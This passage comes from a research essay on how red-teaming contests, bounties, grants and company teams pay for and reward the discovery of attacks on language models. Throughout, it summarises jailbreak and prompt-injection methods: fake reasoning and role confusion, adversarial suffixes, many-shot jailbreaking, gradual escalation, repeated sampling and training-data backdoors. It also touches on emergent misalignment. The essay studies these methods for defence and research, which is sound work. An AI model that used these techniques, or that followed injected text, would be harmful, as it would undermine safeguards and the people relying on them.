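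The prizes mostly rewarded entrants for the number of successful attacks and for being first. Gray Swan also offered fast-tracked job interviews to the ten people with the most successes. However, to win a share of $10,000 for finding harmless requests that a model wrongly refused, entrants had to submit examples that were "meaningfully distinct from each other". If organisers applied that condition to attacks, entrants would gain less by reusing a template.

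In October 2026 Gray Swan began its largest contest yet, again on indirect prompt injection, with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the AI company Reflection AI. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, thinks fewer people are now able and willing to do this work (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, since the attacker may have to set up a web page or plant an image where the agent will find it.

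Fredrikson was promoting a new platform that included training for beginners, so he had a reason to say skilled people were scarce. The platform's online community hasn't shrunk from its peak of about 15,000, though Fredrikson says it would have without a lot of work. The fall in entrants between the two earlier contests fits his account, but the second of those contests also offered much less money.

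Better evidence comes from a ten-day contest that the bounty company HackerOne ran with the training firm Hack The Box in September 2025. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 217 people solved at least one of the contest's eleven challenges. About 98% of them solved the introductory challenge, but only 74 (34%) solved the last, which had several layers of defence. Of those 74, 73 solved at least ten challenges in total. Known techniques were enough for the easier challenges, and a small group did nearly all the difficult work.

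If Fredrikson is right, contests may be losing the variety of backgrounds that makes a large crowd useful. A larger prize will attract more effort from specialists, but it won't quickly replace participants from other backgrounds, such as the lawyer from Melbourne.

### Asking for a trend

The Inverse Scaling Prize ran in 2022, and its organisers announced the last winners in 2023. They offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, the reverse of what happens on most tasks. Entrants had to submit a set of test questions that showed this trend across models of several sizes, so a prompt that fooled only one model did not qualify.

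McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), who ran the contest, describe the results in *Inverse Scaling*. They received fewer than a hundred entries over two rounds. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000, and none won a first or second prize. The organisers proposed four causes for the failures:

- The model prefers a sequence it has memorised to the instructions in the prompt.
- It imitates undesirable patterns in its training text, such as common errors of logic.
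- It answers an easier question that resembles the real one.
- It draws the wrong rule from examples in the prompt that are correct but misleading.

One winning task tested a simple prompt injection. The model had to repeat some text without following an instruction inside it, and larger models followed the instruction more often.

Other researchers could test these trends on larger models, and most of the trends didn't last. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested the eleven tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computing power. Performance still got worse with size on four tasks, but it fell and then recovered on six and improved on one. GPT-4 later did almost perfectly on another task where larger models had done worse, which involves judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out.

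These reversals are evidence against the idea that size itself makes such failures worse. They are weaker evidence against the four causes, because a larger model might learn to ignore an easier question that misled a smaller one. The prize still produced knowledge that a collection of exploits can't, because it gave other people specific claims to refute. Entrants supplied the tasks, but the organisers compared them and proposed the causes.

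### HackAPrompt's new technique

More than 2,800 people submitted over 600,000 prompts to HackAPrompt (2023), a competition to find exploits. Entrants had to make a model produce an exact phrase despite instructions that made this difficult. The organisers, Schulhoff and colleagues, sorted the attacks into 29 techniques in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) and described one, "context overflow", as new.

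Entrants could often get ChatGPT to write the phrase, but it tended to add extra words, which spoiled the exact match. Some cut its reply short by exploiting the limit on how much text it could handle at once. We know why this worked, so we could have predicted that it would also work on other models with a similar limit. The method has become less practical as those limits have grown.

Context overflow does fairly well on explanation and prediction, but it explains how to shorten a reply, not why the model obeyed the attacker. Entrants would also have had little reason to invent the technique if the scoring rule had allowed a few words after the phrase.

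### OpenAI's open-weight challenge

In August 2025 OpenAI offered ten prizes of $50,000 for flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights it had just released. It asked for previously unreported vulnerabilities and suggested broad topics such as deception, sabotage and hiding abilities during tests (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025, *Red‑Teaming Challenge*). Each team could submit up to five findings, with a write-up of how it had found them.

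Judges scored each finding from 0 to 10 on five scales:

- how severe the harm would be
- how many people it would affect
- how new the finding was
- how easily others could reproduce it
- how much it contributed to methods of red-teaming

The novelty scale gave 1 point for a simple variation on a known flaw, 5 for a substantially new pathway, and 10 for a "breakthrough class of vulnerability", which is close to paying for new failure classes. But no scale directly scored explanations, so a team that worked out why a familiar attack succeeds might have scored low on novelty.

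MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports over 5,900 participants and more than 600 submissions. The entries' contributions varied considerably. Holistic AI (2025), a company that won a prize, compared testing a model alone with testing it as an agent. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger’s Compliance, and More*, named several ways the model fails, which could help others recognise these failures but doesn't by itself explain them.

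The entry by Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui came closest to explaining why an attack worked. Their attack used fake reasoning, as entrants in Gray Swan's spring contest had done a few months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers trick chatbots into sharing how to make cocaine* (2026) says it won the contest, which presumably means it won one of the ten equal prizes. Durner, who also presented an entry at the closing event, writes in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that Ye and Cui had already examined the model's internal activity. They found that the model represented the planted text much like its own reasoning.

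In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) developed this into a general explanation. Developers label each piece of text with a role, such as the user's request, the output of a tool or the model's own reasoning, and train the model to give each role a different amount of authority. Ye and colleagues argue that the model infers where text came from by how it sounds and doesn't reliably use the labels, so text that imitates a trusted role gets that role's authority.

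To measure this, they placed identical passages of ordinary web text under each label and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Since only the label varied, the classifier couldn't learn from the style of the text. They then gave the models text that sounded like a user but was labelled as tool output. In four open-weight models, the classifier rated this text as 76% to 88% likely to be the user's.

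The explanation does well on the three tests.

1. Explanation. Ye and colleagues rewrote the fake reasoning so that it made the same argument but no longer sounded like the model. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments in the right style did almost as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), which suggests that the model wasn't weighing the argument at all.
2. Prediction. The theory should also apply to ordinary prompt injections, which imitate the user and not the model's own reasoning. In 1,000 such attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the model's internal activity showed the least confusion about the source, and 70% when it showed the most. The researchers could measure the confusion before the model had written a word.
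3. Survival. Fake reasoning was still the leading strategy in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, which included models newer than OpenAI's challenge. This is promising, but nobody has yet shown that the theory holds for a model whose developer has trained it specifically to resist such attacks.

Ye and colleagues measured internal activity only in mid-sized models, so the theory may fit the largest commercial models less well. It also covers only attacks that work by impersonation, which are a large part of prompt injection but just one part of jailbreaking. Even so, their work is the strongest evidence that an open contest can lead to a new explanation of how an attack works.

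The prize can't be given full credit for the fuller paper, which appeared months after the contest with a third author and support from three other organisations. But the prize does seem to have brought the work to an early stage, since the contest entry already included the internal measurements.

### What the rules reward

Entrants in both Gray Swan's and OpenAI's contests used fake reasoning, but only OpenAI's contest led to a tested explanation. OpenAI's rules probably contributed to this, because entrants could submit only five findings, so they gained nothing by repeatedly reusing a template that worked, and having to write about their findings gave them a reason to understand them.

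Access was at least as important. Ye and Cui could look inside gpt-oss-20b because OpenAI had released its weights, whereas Gray Swan's entrants couldn't even see the model's name. A single winner in OpenAI's contest also received more than Gray Swan's whole $40,000 pool, and OpenAI's $500,000 was more than twice the total for Gray Swan's two earlier contests. Only one clear mechanism came from more than 600 submissions, although other entries may contain explanations that nobody has followed up.

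A few contests have asked for more than a single exploit but less than an explanation of the mechanism. One at the hacker conference DEF CON asked for major flaws backed by hundreds of samples, and judges assessed the reports. In an account published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one winner said that software for running many tests automatically was a great help. Gray Swan reports that in another of its contests, some entrants tailored attacks to particular test cases while others built general schemes, which won more often under stricter criteria for success. Organisers can therefore get broader attacks without asking for a theory, but those attacks may come without an explanation, as Gray Swan's templates did.

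Judging submissions for novelty or insight takes more work. Gray Swan's automated judges could handle 67,634 submissions because they only had to decide whether each attack had worked. OpenAI recruited specialists from its own staff, Anthropic, UK AISI and elsewhere, who had a few weeks to assess the entries. A panel like that could not read tens of thousands of reports, which is a practical reason to limit the number of findings per team. The extra work may also explain why contests for single exploits are so much more common, and why the $20,000 contest that Nasr and colleagues ran gave points for the length of an attack, which is easy to measure.

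### Who analyses the entries and who can see them

Ye and Cui did much of their own analysis, but in most contests the organisers sort the entries by what they have in common. Only someone with the full collection can see which attacks transfer, or notice that one person wrote a whole group of them. Others need the full collection too if they want to check the organisers' sorting or look for a rare strategy it missed.

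Gray Swan gives different groups different parts of the data from the contest reported in March 2026. Each participating developer gets the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, while UK AISI and the American agency CAISI get everything. The public gets the testing environment and 95 attacks on Qwen, but not most of the attacks. CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its own measurements and the design of later contests.

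The organisers chose those 95 attacks because none of them worked on any closed model, which makes them fairly safe to publish. It also makes them a poor sample for studying weaknesses that models share, since the most useful attacks for that work on many models. Gray Swan will test a model against the full set on request, but a researcher who learns only how often the model fails can't compare the attacks themselves.

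Other organisers have been more open. HackAPrompt published its prompts, and the Inverse Scaling Prize published its winning tasks. Microsoft ran a contest from December 2024 to February 2025 in which entrants attacked specific defences against prompt injection. MSRC's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) presents the data as a resource for others as well as for the company. OpenAI let entrants keep their findings private only until the deadline.

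Full publication would be harder to justify for attacks that still work on widely used agents. Gray Swan could instead give vetted outside researchers the complete records under an agreement that lets them publish general findings but not the attacks. It already gives vetted red-teamers access to models without guardrails in private contests under non-disclosure agreements, and a stored collection of attacks doesn't seem obviously more dangerous.

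## Who paid for the attack mechanisms known today

OpenAI's prize led to one well-tested explanation, but we can't infer from a single success where such explanations usually come from. Another approach is to start with well-known discoveries and trace their funding. Papers list their authors' employers, often name their funders, and sometimes describe each author's contribution.

Eight discoveries published between 2023 and 2026 have good enough records to show who paid for them. Five predate 2025. Their success rates are out of date because developers have since replaced the models involved, but several of the weaknesses remain.

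### Grants for broader research

An adversarial suffix is a string of text, found by a computer program, that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched for suffixes on small open-weight models, then tried them on commercial models whose internals they had never seen. At least one suffix worked on 86.6% of 388 harmful requests to GPT-3.5 and 46.9% to GPT-4, but only 2.1% to Claude 2. Developers had mostly trained their models to resist tricks written by people, and the optimised text got around that training.

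The discovery is useful for prediction, since the suffixes worked on new requests and new models, but less useful for explanation. Zou and colleagues suspected that suffixes transferred so easily to GPT-3.5 because one of their open-weight models had learned from ChatGPT's answers, but they couldn't fully account for the transfer. Individual suffixes probably didn't last long, since the researchers warned the companies before publishing and expected their examples to stop working. Researchers still use automated search, as in UK AISI's recent attack on safeguard classifiers.

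The researchers worked at Carnegie Mellon University, the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind and a research centre run by the engineering company Bosch. The US Air Force, the defence research agency DARPA, the US Army and the National Science Foundation funded them, while the Center for AI Safety supplied computing power. The award numbers suggest that these grants began between 2015 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the funders can hardly have had chatbot jailbreaks in mind. They seem to have funded broader research, which left the researchers free to turn to language models once these became worth attacking. This is closer to HHMI's approach, which lets researchers change direction, than to a grant for studying a chosen question.

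A grant with a broad purpose also helped pay for the first systematic study of indirect prompt injection. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that a model which reads web pages or emails may treat text in them as instructions. They attacked several applications they had built and Microsoft's Bing Chat. For the Bing Chat attacks, they stored the pages on their own computer so that nobody else would come across them. Many attacks worked on the first attempt, but the researchers didn't measure a success rate, which they thought would need a separate study.

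They argued that such systems blur the line between data and instructions, much as a computer does when it runs untrusted code. They didn't test this explanation by removing the supposed cause, but they used the comparison to anticipate attacks on systems that barely existed yet, including injections that spread by email or persist in an assistant's memory. The prediction has held up well, since one of the four exploits that Constantin described in July 2026 worked by poisoning an agent's memory. The class of failure also persists, as attackers broke every model in Gray Swan's contest on it.

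The team came from Saarland University, the German security company sequire technology, and CISPA, a German research centre for information security. The European Union paid for part of the work through ELSA, a programme on secure and safe AI.

### Company staff with and without inside access

During 2023, developers increased the amount of text a model could read at once from about the length of a long essay to that of several novels. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that this made a new kind of attack possible. Models can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt, an ability called in-context learning, and with enough examples of misbehaviour the pattern can override safety training. In one set of tests on Claude 2.0, the attack never worked with five examples but worked consistently with 256.

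The researchers could describe the effect of adding examples with a simple formula:

difficulty = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, and difficulty is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the harmful answer, so lower is better for the attacker. C sets how high difficulty starts, α sets how quickly it falls as examples are added, and K is its floor.

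If K is zero and α is 0.5, using four times as many examples halves the difficulty. If extra safety training doubles C, the attacker can cancel the improvement by quadrupling the number of examples. If training reduced α to zero, extra examples would not help the attacker.

Ordinary safety training raised C but didn't reduce α, and training the model on examples of the attack had much the same result. This explains why a defence that looks good against short prompts can fail against longer ones, and it gives developers a more useful measure than whether one attack still works. Adding a warning to the prompt did much better, cutting the success rate from 61% to 2% in one test, but the researchers hadn't yet checked how much it would harm the model's ordinary usefulness.

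Learning from harmless examples followed the same kind of curve. Anil and colleagues took this as some evidence that in-context learning is the cause. If so, a developer may struggle to remove the weakness without damaging an ability that customers want. By late 2024, many-shot jailbreaking alone worked on only 6.3% of requests to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one test, but it still made another attack far more efficient.

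Thirty of the paper's 34 authors had Anthropic affiliations, and the acknowledgements name no outside funder. Other academics had already tried shorter versions of the attack, so an outside team could have found it but could hardly have carried out the whole analysis, which compared models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and followed models through training.

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), all Microsoft staff, studied gradual escalation in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, using only the access that ordinary customers had. In this attack, the attacker starts with a harmless question and moves towards the forbidden one in small steps. They think it works because a model gives a lot of weight to recent text, especially its own, while many safeguards check the user's messages for something harmful. With up to ten attempts per task, their automated version succeeded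 at least once on 49 of 50 tasks with GPT-4 and on all 50 with Gemini Pro.

All three authors worked for Microsoft. They reported the attack to five companies, including their own, and waited three months before publishing. One of the companies worked with them to improve its filters.

At least one newer defence did not remove the weakness. Researchers had reported that a method called circuit breakers cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to 3.8%. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reported a 54.2% success rate for automated escalation attacks on a model with this defence. The automated scoring was unreliable, so the exact figure is doubtful, but researchers also confirmed by hand that such attacks worked.

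### A fellowship project with several backers

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply another time. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made trivial changes to a request and kept trying until the model complied. A single plain request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Up to 10,000 varied attempts per request produced harmful answers to 78% of requests on that model and 89% on GPT-4o.

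The researchers also found that repeating the same request unchanged was much less effective than varying it. Resending a version that had worked produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time, which suggests that the attack relied more on variety and chance than on any particular wording. They could use the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the success rate after several thousand more, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. They based these forecasts on a power law, in which progress slows in a regular way as attempts accumulate.

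A smooth curve can appear without a mechanism, so this is weaker evidence for one than it looks. Suppose three requests have a 10%, 1% and 0.1% chance of success on each independent attempt. Their average chance of at least one success is 4% after one attempt, 25% after ten, 58% after a hundred and 88% after a thousand. The curve rises steadily because some requests are easier than others, but it doesn't show why they are easier.

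Later work has disputed the curve as well. According to *Escaping Alignment*, success rates don't follow a clean power law, and an apparent change in the law after many attempts may come from using too few requests. Simple checks can also overstate success. In an experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating an unchanged request appeared to succeed 100% of the time when a program only looked for phrases of refusal, but 50% of the time under a stricter automated judge and 42% in an informal manual review. Hughes and colleagues checked every apparent success by hand, so their results are less prone to this error. The weakness is probably real, but the explanation for it is unsettled.

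The funding was just as complicated. The project's three leaders were affiliated with MATS, the fellowship programme, and one of them also worked for the speech-recognition company Speechmatics. MATS paid one of the three for part of the project. Anthropic gave all three funding and computing credits, and its staff supervised the work. Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder, paid for computing power, and OpenAI provided access and engineering help so that the team could attack its voice system. Calling this a fellowship discovery would fairly credit the people who did most of the work, but it would leave out much of the money and guidance.

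### Poisoned training data

Someone who can plant documents in a model's training data may be able to give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger. Earlier studies assumed the attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models very hard to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the attack's success depends on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the data.

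The researchers trained 72 models of four sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The backdoor was deliberately useless and made the model write gibberish.

Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data separately from the number of poisoned documents, and showed that the number of poisoned documents was what mattered. Their guess at the reason was that a model has to be trained on poisoned text in a certain number of separate steps. The finding also held for another family of models, for a different hidden behaviour and for the later training that developers use to make a model follow instructions. The researchers didn't test whether these backdoors would last through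 realistic safety training, and further training on clean text gradually weakened one of them.

The researchers came from UK AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI), the University of Oxford and ETH Zurich, and some of the work ran on publicly funded British computers. According to the contribution notes, Ed Chapman of the Turing Institute and Xander Davies of UK AISI and Oxford ran the experiments that led to the central idea. Javier Rando, of Anthropic and ETH Zurich, then ran the large training experiments with advice from two Anthropic colleagues. Publicly funded institutions therefore get most of the credit for the idea, and Anthropic gets most of it for the main demonstration.

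### Two independent researchers

The leading example from 2026, the theory of role confusion, began outside any large organisation as a prize entry by Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui. Both list themselves as independent researchers, and their co-author works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

An experiment by Ye and colleagues shows how little the labels on a model's text may affect it. They took a conversation in which the model had reasoned about gardening and measured how strongly its internal activity marked the reasoning as its own. The score was 85% with the correct labels, 83% with no labels and 85% when everything was labelled as the user's. This was a case study of one small model, but it fits their results in others. They also got fake reasoning past OpenAI's GPT-5 models on 17% to 52% of harmful requests.

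### Two findings about fine-tuning

Researchers made two other striking discoveries in 2025. Both concern fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data.

Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it express harmful views on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Others have since produced it with bad medical and financial advice in three families of open-weight models, according to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). Unlike a jailbroken model, a model with emergent misalignment may still refuse direct requests for harmful help. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the misalignment varied between questions and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict where it would appear.

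The other discovery, by Cloud and colleagues, is subliminal learning. A model told to be obsessed with cats writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats too. The effect appeared reliably in several of OpenAI's models. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole model.

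Either finding could help explain future attacks, particularly those that use poisoned data. But both describe surprising effects of training and don't yet explain why a known set of exploits works, so neither counts towards the eight.

### The eight discoveries compared

UK AISI's own staff developed the last attack on the list, an automated attack on classifiers. The table applies the three tests to each discovery. The entries are judgements, and "partly" covers a fairly wide range of cases.

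| Discovery | Explanation | Prediction | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection (2023) | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial suffixes (2023) | Partly | Yes | The search method, but probably not individual suffixes |
| Many-shot jailbreaking (2024) | Partly | Yes | Yes, though weaker alone by late 2024 |
| Gradual escalation (2024) | Partly | Partly | Yes, against one newer defence |
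| Repeated sampling (2024) | Partly, and disputed | Yes | Probably |
| Data poisoning (2025) | Partly | Yes, up to 13 billion parameters | Unknown |
| Automated attack on classifiers (2026) | Partly | Yes, at two companies | Yes, for at least a few months |
| Role confusion (2026) | Yes | Yes | Probably |

With most of these discoveries, researchers can predict model failures better than they can explain them. A funder who insisted on a complete explanation would have rejected nearly all of the discoveries, including several that changed how researchers test models.

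The next table sorts the same discoveries by who paid. A mixed case appears in every row that contributed to it.

| Source of support | Discoveries it paid for almost entirely | Mixed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Open bounty or prize | None | Role confusion |
| Research grant | None | Adversarial suffixes, indirect prompt injection, repeated sampling |
| Fellowship | None | Repeated sampling |
| Developer's staff | Many-shot jailbreaking, gradual escalation | Adversarial suffixes, repeated sampling, data poisoning |
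| Government institute's staff | Automated attack on classifiers | Data poisoning |
| University or other employer | None | Adversarial suffixes, indirect prompt injection, repeated sampling, data poisoning, role confusion |

Five of the eight cases are mixed. Developers' salaried staff contributed to five of the eight, and none involved an ordinary bounty. This seems to favour salaries and other money paid in advance, as we would expect from Manso's model. But there is little support for directed grants in the strict sense, because none of the research grants clearly paid for work on a question about language-model attacks that the funder had chosen beforehand.

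### Explanations from later researchers

Often one group discovers an attack and another explains it. Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in 2023 with European and university funding. Three years later, Ye and Cui published the best-tested explanation of why it works. Crediting only one of these papers would leave out either the discovery or the explanation.

The same thing is happening to the two causes that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) describes experiments on attention heads, small parts of a network that determine which earlier text influences the next word. Researchers disabled heads and watched how a jailbreak's success changed. They found that some heads support refusal and others support continuing the text. This is much more direct evidence of competing objectives than Wei and colleagues could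 obtain from commercial models.

One theory is unlikely to cover every jailbreak. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that different jailbreaks may succeed for different reasons, and that the same jailbreak may work on requests about violence but not on requests about cyberattacks. Its method looks for the smallest set of internal changes that would make a model refuse a request it had been jailbroken into answering. Six changes were enough on average, whereas earlier methods often failed after twenty. This is close to testing a supposed cause by removing it, but each explanation covers only one successful jailbreak.

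### Ideas that hobbyists had first

Some of the eight discoveries grew out of tricks that ordinary users had already found, apparently without being paid. Zou and colleagues write that part of their approach came from people who jailbreak models by hand. Those people had noticed that a model which begins by agreeing to a request tends to go on to fulfill it. A simple handwritten version of the trick worked on 5.7% of requests to GPT-3.5, while the researchers' automated suffixes, which exploit the same tendency, worked on 86.6%.

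Users were also early to try indirect prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues mention people who had put instructions for Bing Chat on their own web pages. Twitter users had discovered that a certain piece of text could stop the chatbot mid-sentence, and the researchers turned this into one of their demonstrations. Their own contribution was to recognise that an attacker could use planted text against other people, and to work out the possible consequences.

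Fake reasoning has a similar history, since entrants in Gray Swan's contest were using it before Ye and Cui explained why it works.

Hobbyists were less likely to make some of the other discoveries. Somebody chatting with a model could stumble on gradual escalation, but finding that poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents took dozens of training runs. Open participation seems most useful for noticing strange behaviour in finished products. It is much less useful when an experiment requires a lot of computing power or a model the public can't inspect.

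### Why these counts are not success rates

Four of the eight discoveries in the second table appeared before Anthropic's 2024 jailbreak bounty, so bounties had little chance to contribute to them. This is one reason the table doesn't show that developers' staff are the best investment and bounties the worst.

Differences in who publishes also distort the record. Academics need papers for their careers, and companies can use them to attract staff and show that they take safety seriously. A bounty hunter usually gains little from writing a paper and may have signed an agreement that forbids it. Private bounty reports could contain other mechanisms, but we can't tell from the published record whether they do.

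The same bias affects company research, since companies also choose what to publish. A count of papers could therefore understate what both salaried teams and bounty hunters discover.

Affiliations are also a crude measure of credit. Stanford appears on *Many Shot Jailbreaking* because of Rylan Schaeffer, who calls himself "very much a middle author" and explains on his website that he only ran tests on open-weight models and helped answer reviewers. Giving each institution an equal share would credit Stanford with far more than he claims. Acknowledgements instead understate institutions' contributions, because they tend to mention grants and donated computing power but not the salaries that paid for most of the work.

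The result also depends on which discoveries are counted. These eight are well known, and attacks with memorable names and high success rates are more likely to become well known. Adding the two findings about fine-tuning would bring the total to ten. With so few cases, one or two decisions about what qualifies as a mechanism could change which funding source appears to have paid for the most discoveries.

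Even a perfect list would leave out the cost. Suppose a company spends $20 million on a red team that discovers two mechanisms, while a $500,000 contest produces one. Each of the team's discoveries cost $10 million, twenty times as much as the contest's. But if sponsors had to run twenty such contests to get that one discovery, the cost per discovery would be the same. A proper comparison would require funders to publish what they spent on every project, including the ones that found nothing.

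## What grant funds, fellowships and staff teams report about their own output

Programmes report how much they gave away, how many people applied and sometimes how many papers followed. They seldom report full costs or failed projects, and none of the programmes below seems to count attack mechanisms.

### Three funds that named their topics in advance

Three large funds have come closer to true directed grants than the research grants behind the eight discoveries.

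| Fund | Money | Size of grant | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (from 2025) | £27 million | Usually £50,000 to £1 million | Up to about two years |
| Open Philanthropy's call (2025) | About $40 million planned | Usually $50,000 to $5 million | Half a year to two years for single projects |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants (2023 to 2024) | $10 million | $100,000 to $2 million | One year for student awards |

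UK AISI leads the Alignment Project, with money from governments, philanthropies and AI companies. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If those 60 share the whole £27 million, they will receive an average of £450,000 each.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The fund also covers AI control, which means preventing harm from a system that is trying to cause it. In both fields the danger comes from the model, whereas in a jailbreak or a prompt injection it comes from a person. Attack research was still eligible, as UK AISI told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it would consider studies of new threats if they were relevant to AI safety. But it had chosen its listed topics from areas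 it thought the safety community underrates, and jailbreaks already get plenty of attention.

UK AISI's announcement doesn't give the number of projects on attacks or robustness, and none of the three projects it describes is mainly about either. The non-profit LawZero is building an AI system whose reasoning people can inspect, economists at Yale and MIT are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, and two Stanford researchers want to make training more predictable. LawZero also plans to track how trustworthy web data is, which might eventually help against planted text.

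The winners' institutions describe three more projects. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* announces a two-year project in which five full-time researchers will study whether models notice that they are being tested. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerous system, and a study of what data an AI agent needs in order to reflect people's honest preferences.

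We can infer little about the other 54 projects from these six. If 20 of the 60 were attack studies, six projects picked at random would include none of them about 8% of the time. If only six were, that would happen about half the time. These six also weren't picked at random, so we can conclude only that the fund's publicity doesn't feature attack research.

UK AISI recommends 4 to 6 months for projects that it funds directly and 6 to 24 months for the fund's other projects, though it makes exceptions, as it did for the Tübingen grant. It normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones. If a team can't finish and has no valid reason, the funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back.

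UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks for original ideas that go beyond incremental improvements, but also for clearly defined objectives and expected outcomes. A researcher studying why an attack works can promise to run certain experiments, but not to find the explanation. If the grant's milestones are experiments, the funder still pays for an honest failure, as Manso's model implies it should, but if they are results, the grant begins to resemble a bounty.

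Researchers also can't count on a second grant. UK AISI first said that applications for another round would open in the summer. It later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. This makes it risky to start work that needs several years of support.

Each team must submit a final report, which UK AISI checks against the agreed outcomes. Many projects are probably still running, so the announcements mostly describe plans. The final reports could show what directed grants produce if UK AISI publishes them, including those from projects that failed.

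### Jailbreaks as a favourite topic

Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, gave attacks a much larger place. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) lists 21 research areas and marks eight as favourites. Four of the eight belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, and jailbreaks are among them. The planned $40 million was a large sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. (Open Philanthropy is also the main funder of Transformer, a news outlet.)

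Open Philanthropy asked, under the heading of jailbreaks, for new techniques for finding inputs that make an agent pursue goals its developer clearly tried to prevent. A technique is more general than an exploit because it can produce many exploits, but a team could invent a technique without explaining anything. Explanations fit better under another of the funder's favourite topics, using knowledge of a model's internal workings for practical tasks such as finding attacks. Even a directed grant can therefore end up buying exploits if the funder's wording allows it.

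Open Philanthropy admitted that its list leaned towards areas its evaluators already knew. It gave priority to proposals that fit the list but expected to fund some others, which matters because a funder can't list a type of failure that nobody has noticed yet.

The call was partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding, which Open Philanthropy could measure by counting applications. The research will take longer to judge, because a two-year project that began in the summer of 2025 still has months to run. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists the recipients of an earlier $16.6 million in funding by research direction. A similar list for the 2025 call would let outsiders trace the papers it funded.

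Some philanthropic money supports an organisation instead of a project. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving among the principal supporters of FAR.AI, which planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. An organisation with that much money can pursue research that would be too risky for a six-month project. FAR.AI aims for three to five "major technical breakthroughs" by 2028 but doesn't define a breakthrough, so its funders may find it hard to tell whether it has made any.

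### OpenAI's fast grants

OpenAI announced its Superalignment Fast Grants in December 2023, with support from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The grants were for research on keeping control of AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI suggested topics such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and ways for people or weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs.

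In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved the team that the programme was named after. No public evaluation of the grants seems to exist. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announces a $7.5 million contribution to the Alignment Project, argues that outside researchers are well placed to do exploratory and theoretical work but cites no results from the earlier programme. We can't tell from this whether the fast grants did badly or whether nobody evaluated them.

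### What fellowships report

Fellowships publish more about their results, mainly about people and papers.

| Programme | Recent size | Length | Stipend | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | About 120 offers for summer 2026 | About three months, with extensions for some | $15,000 | $12,000 |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | More than 200 fellows since early 2025 | Four months | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month |

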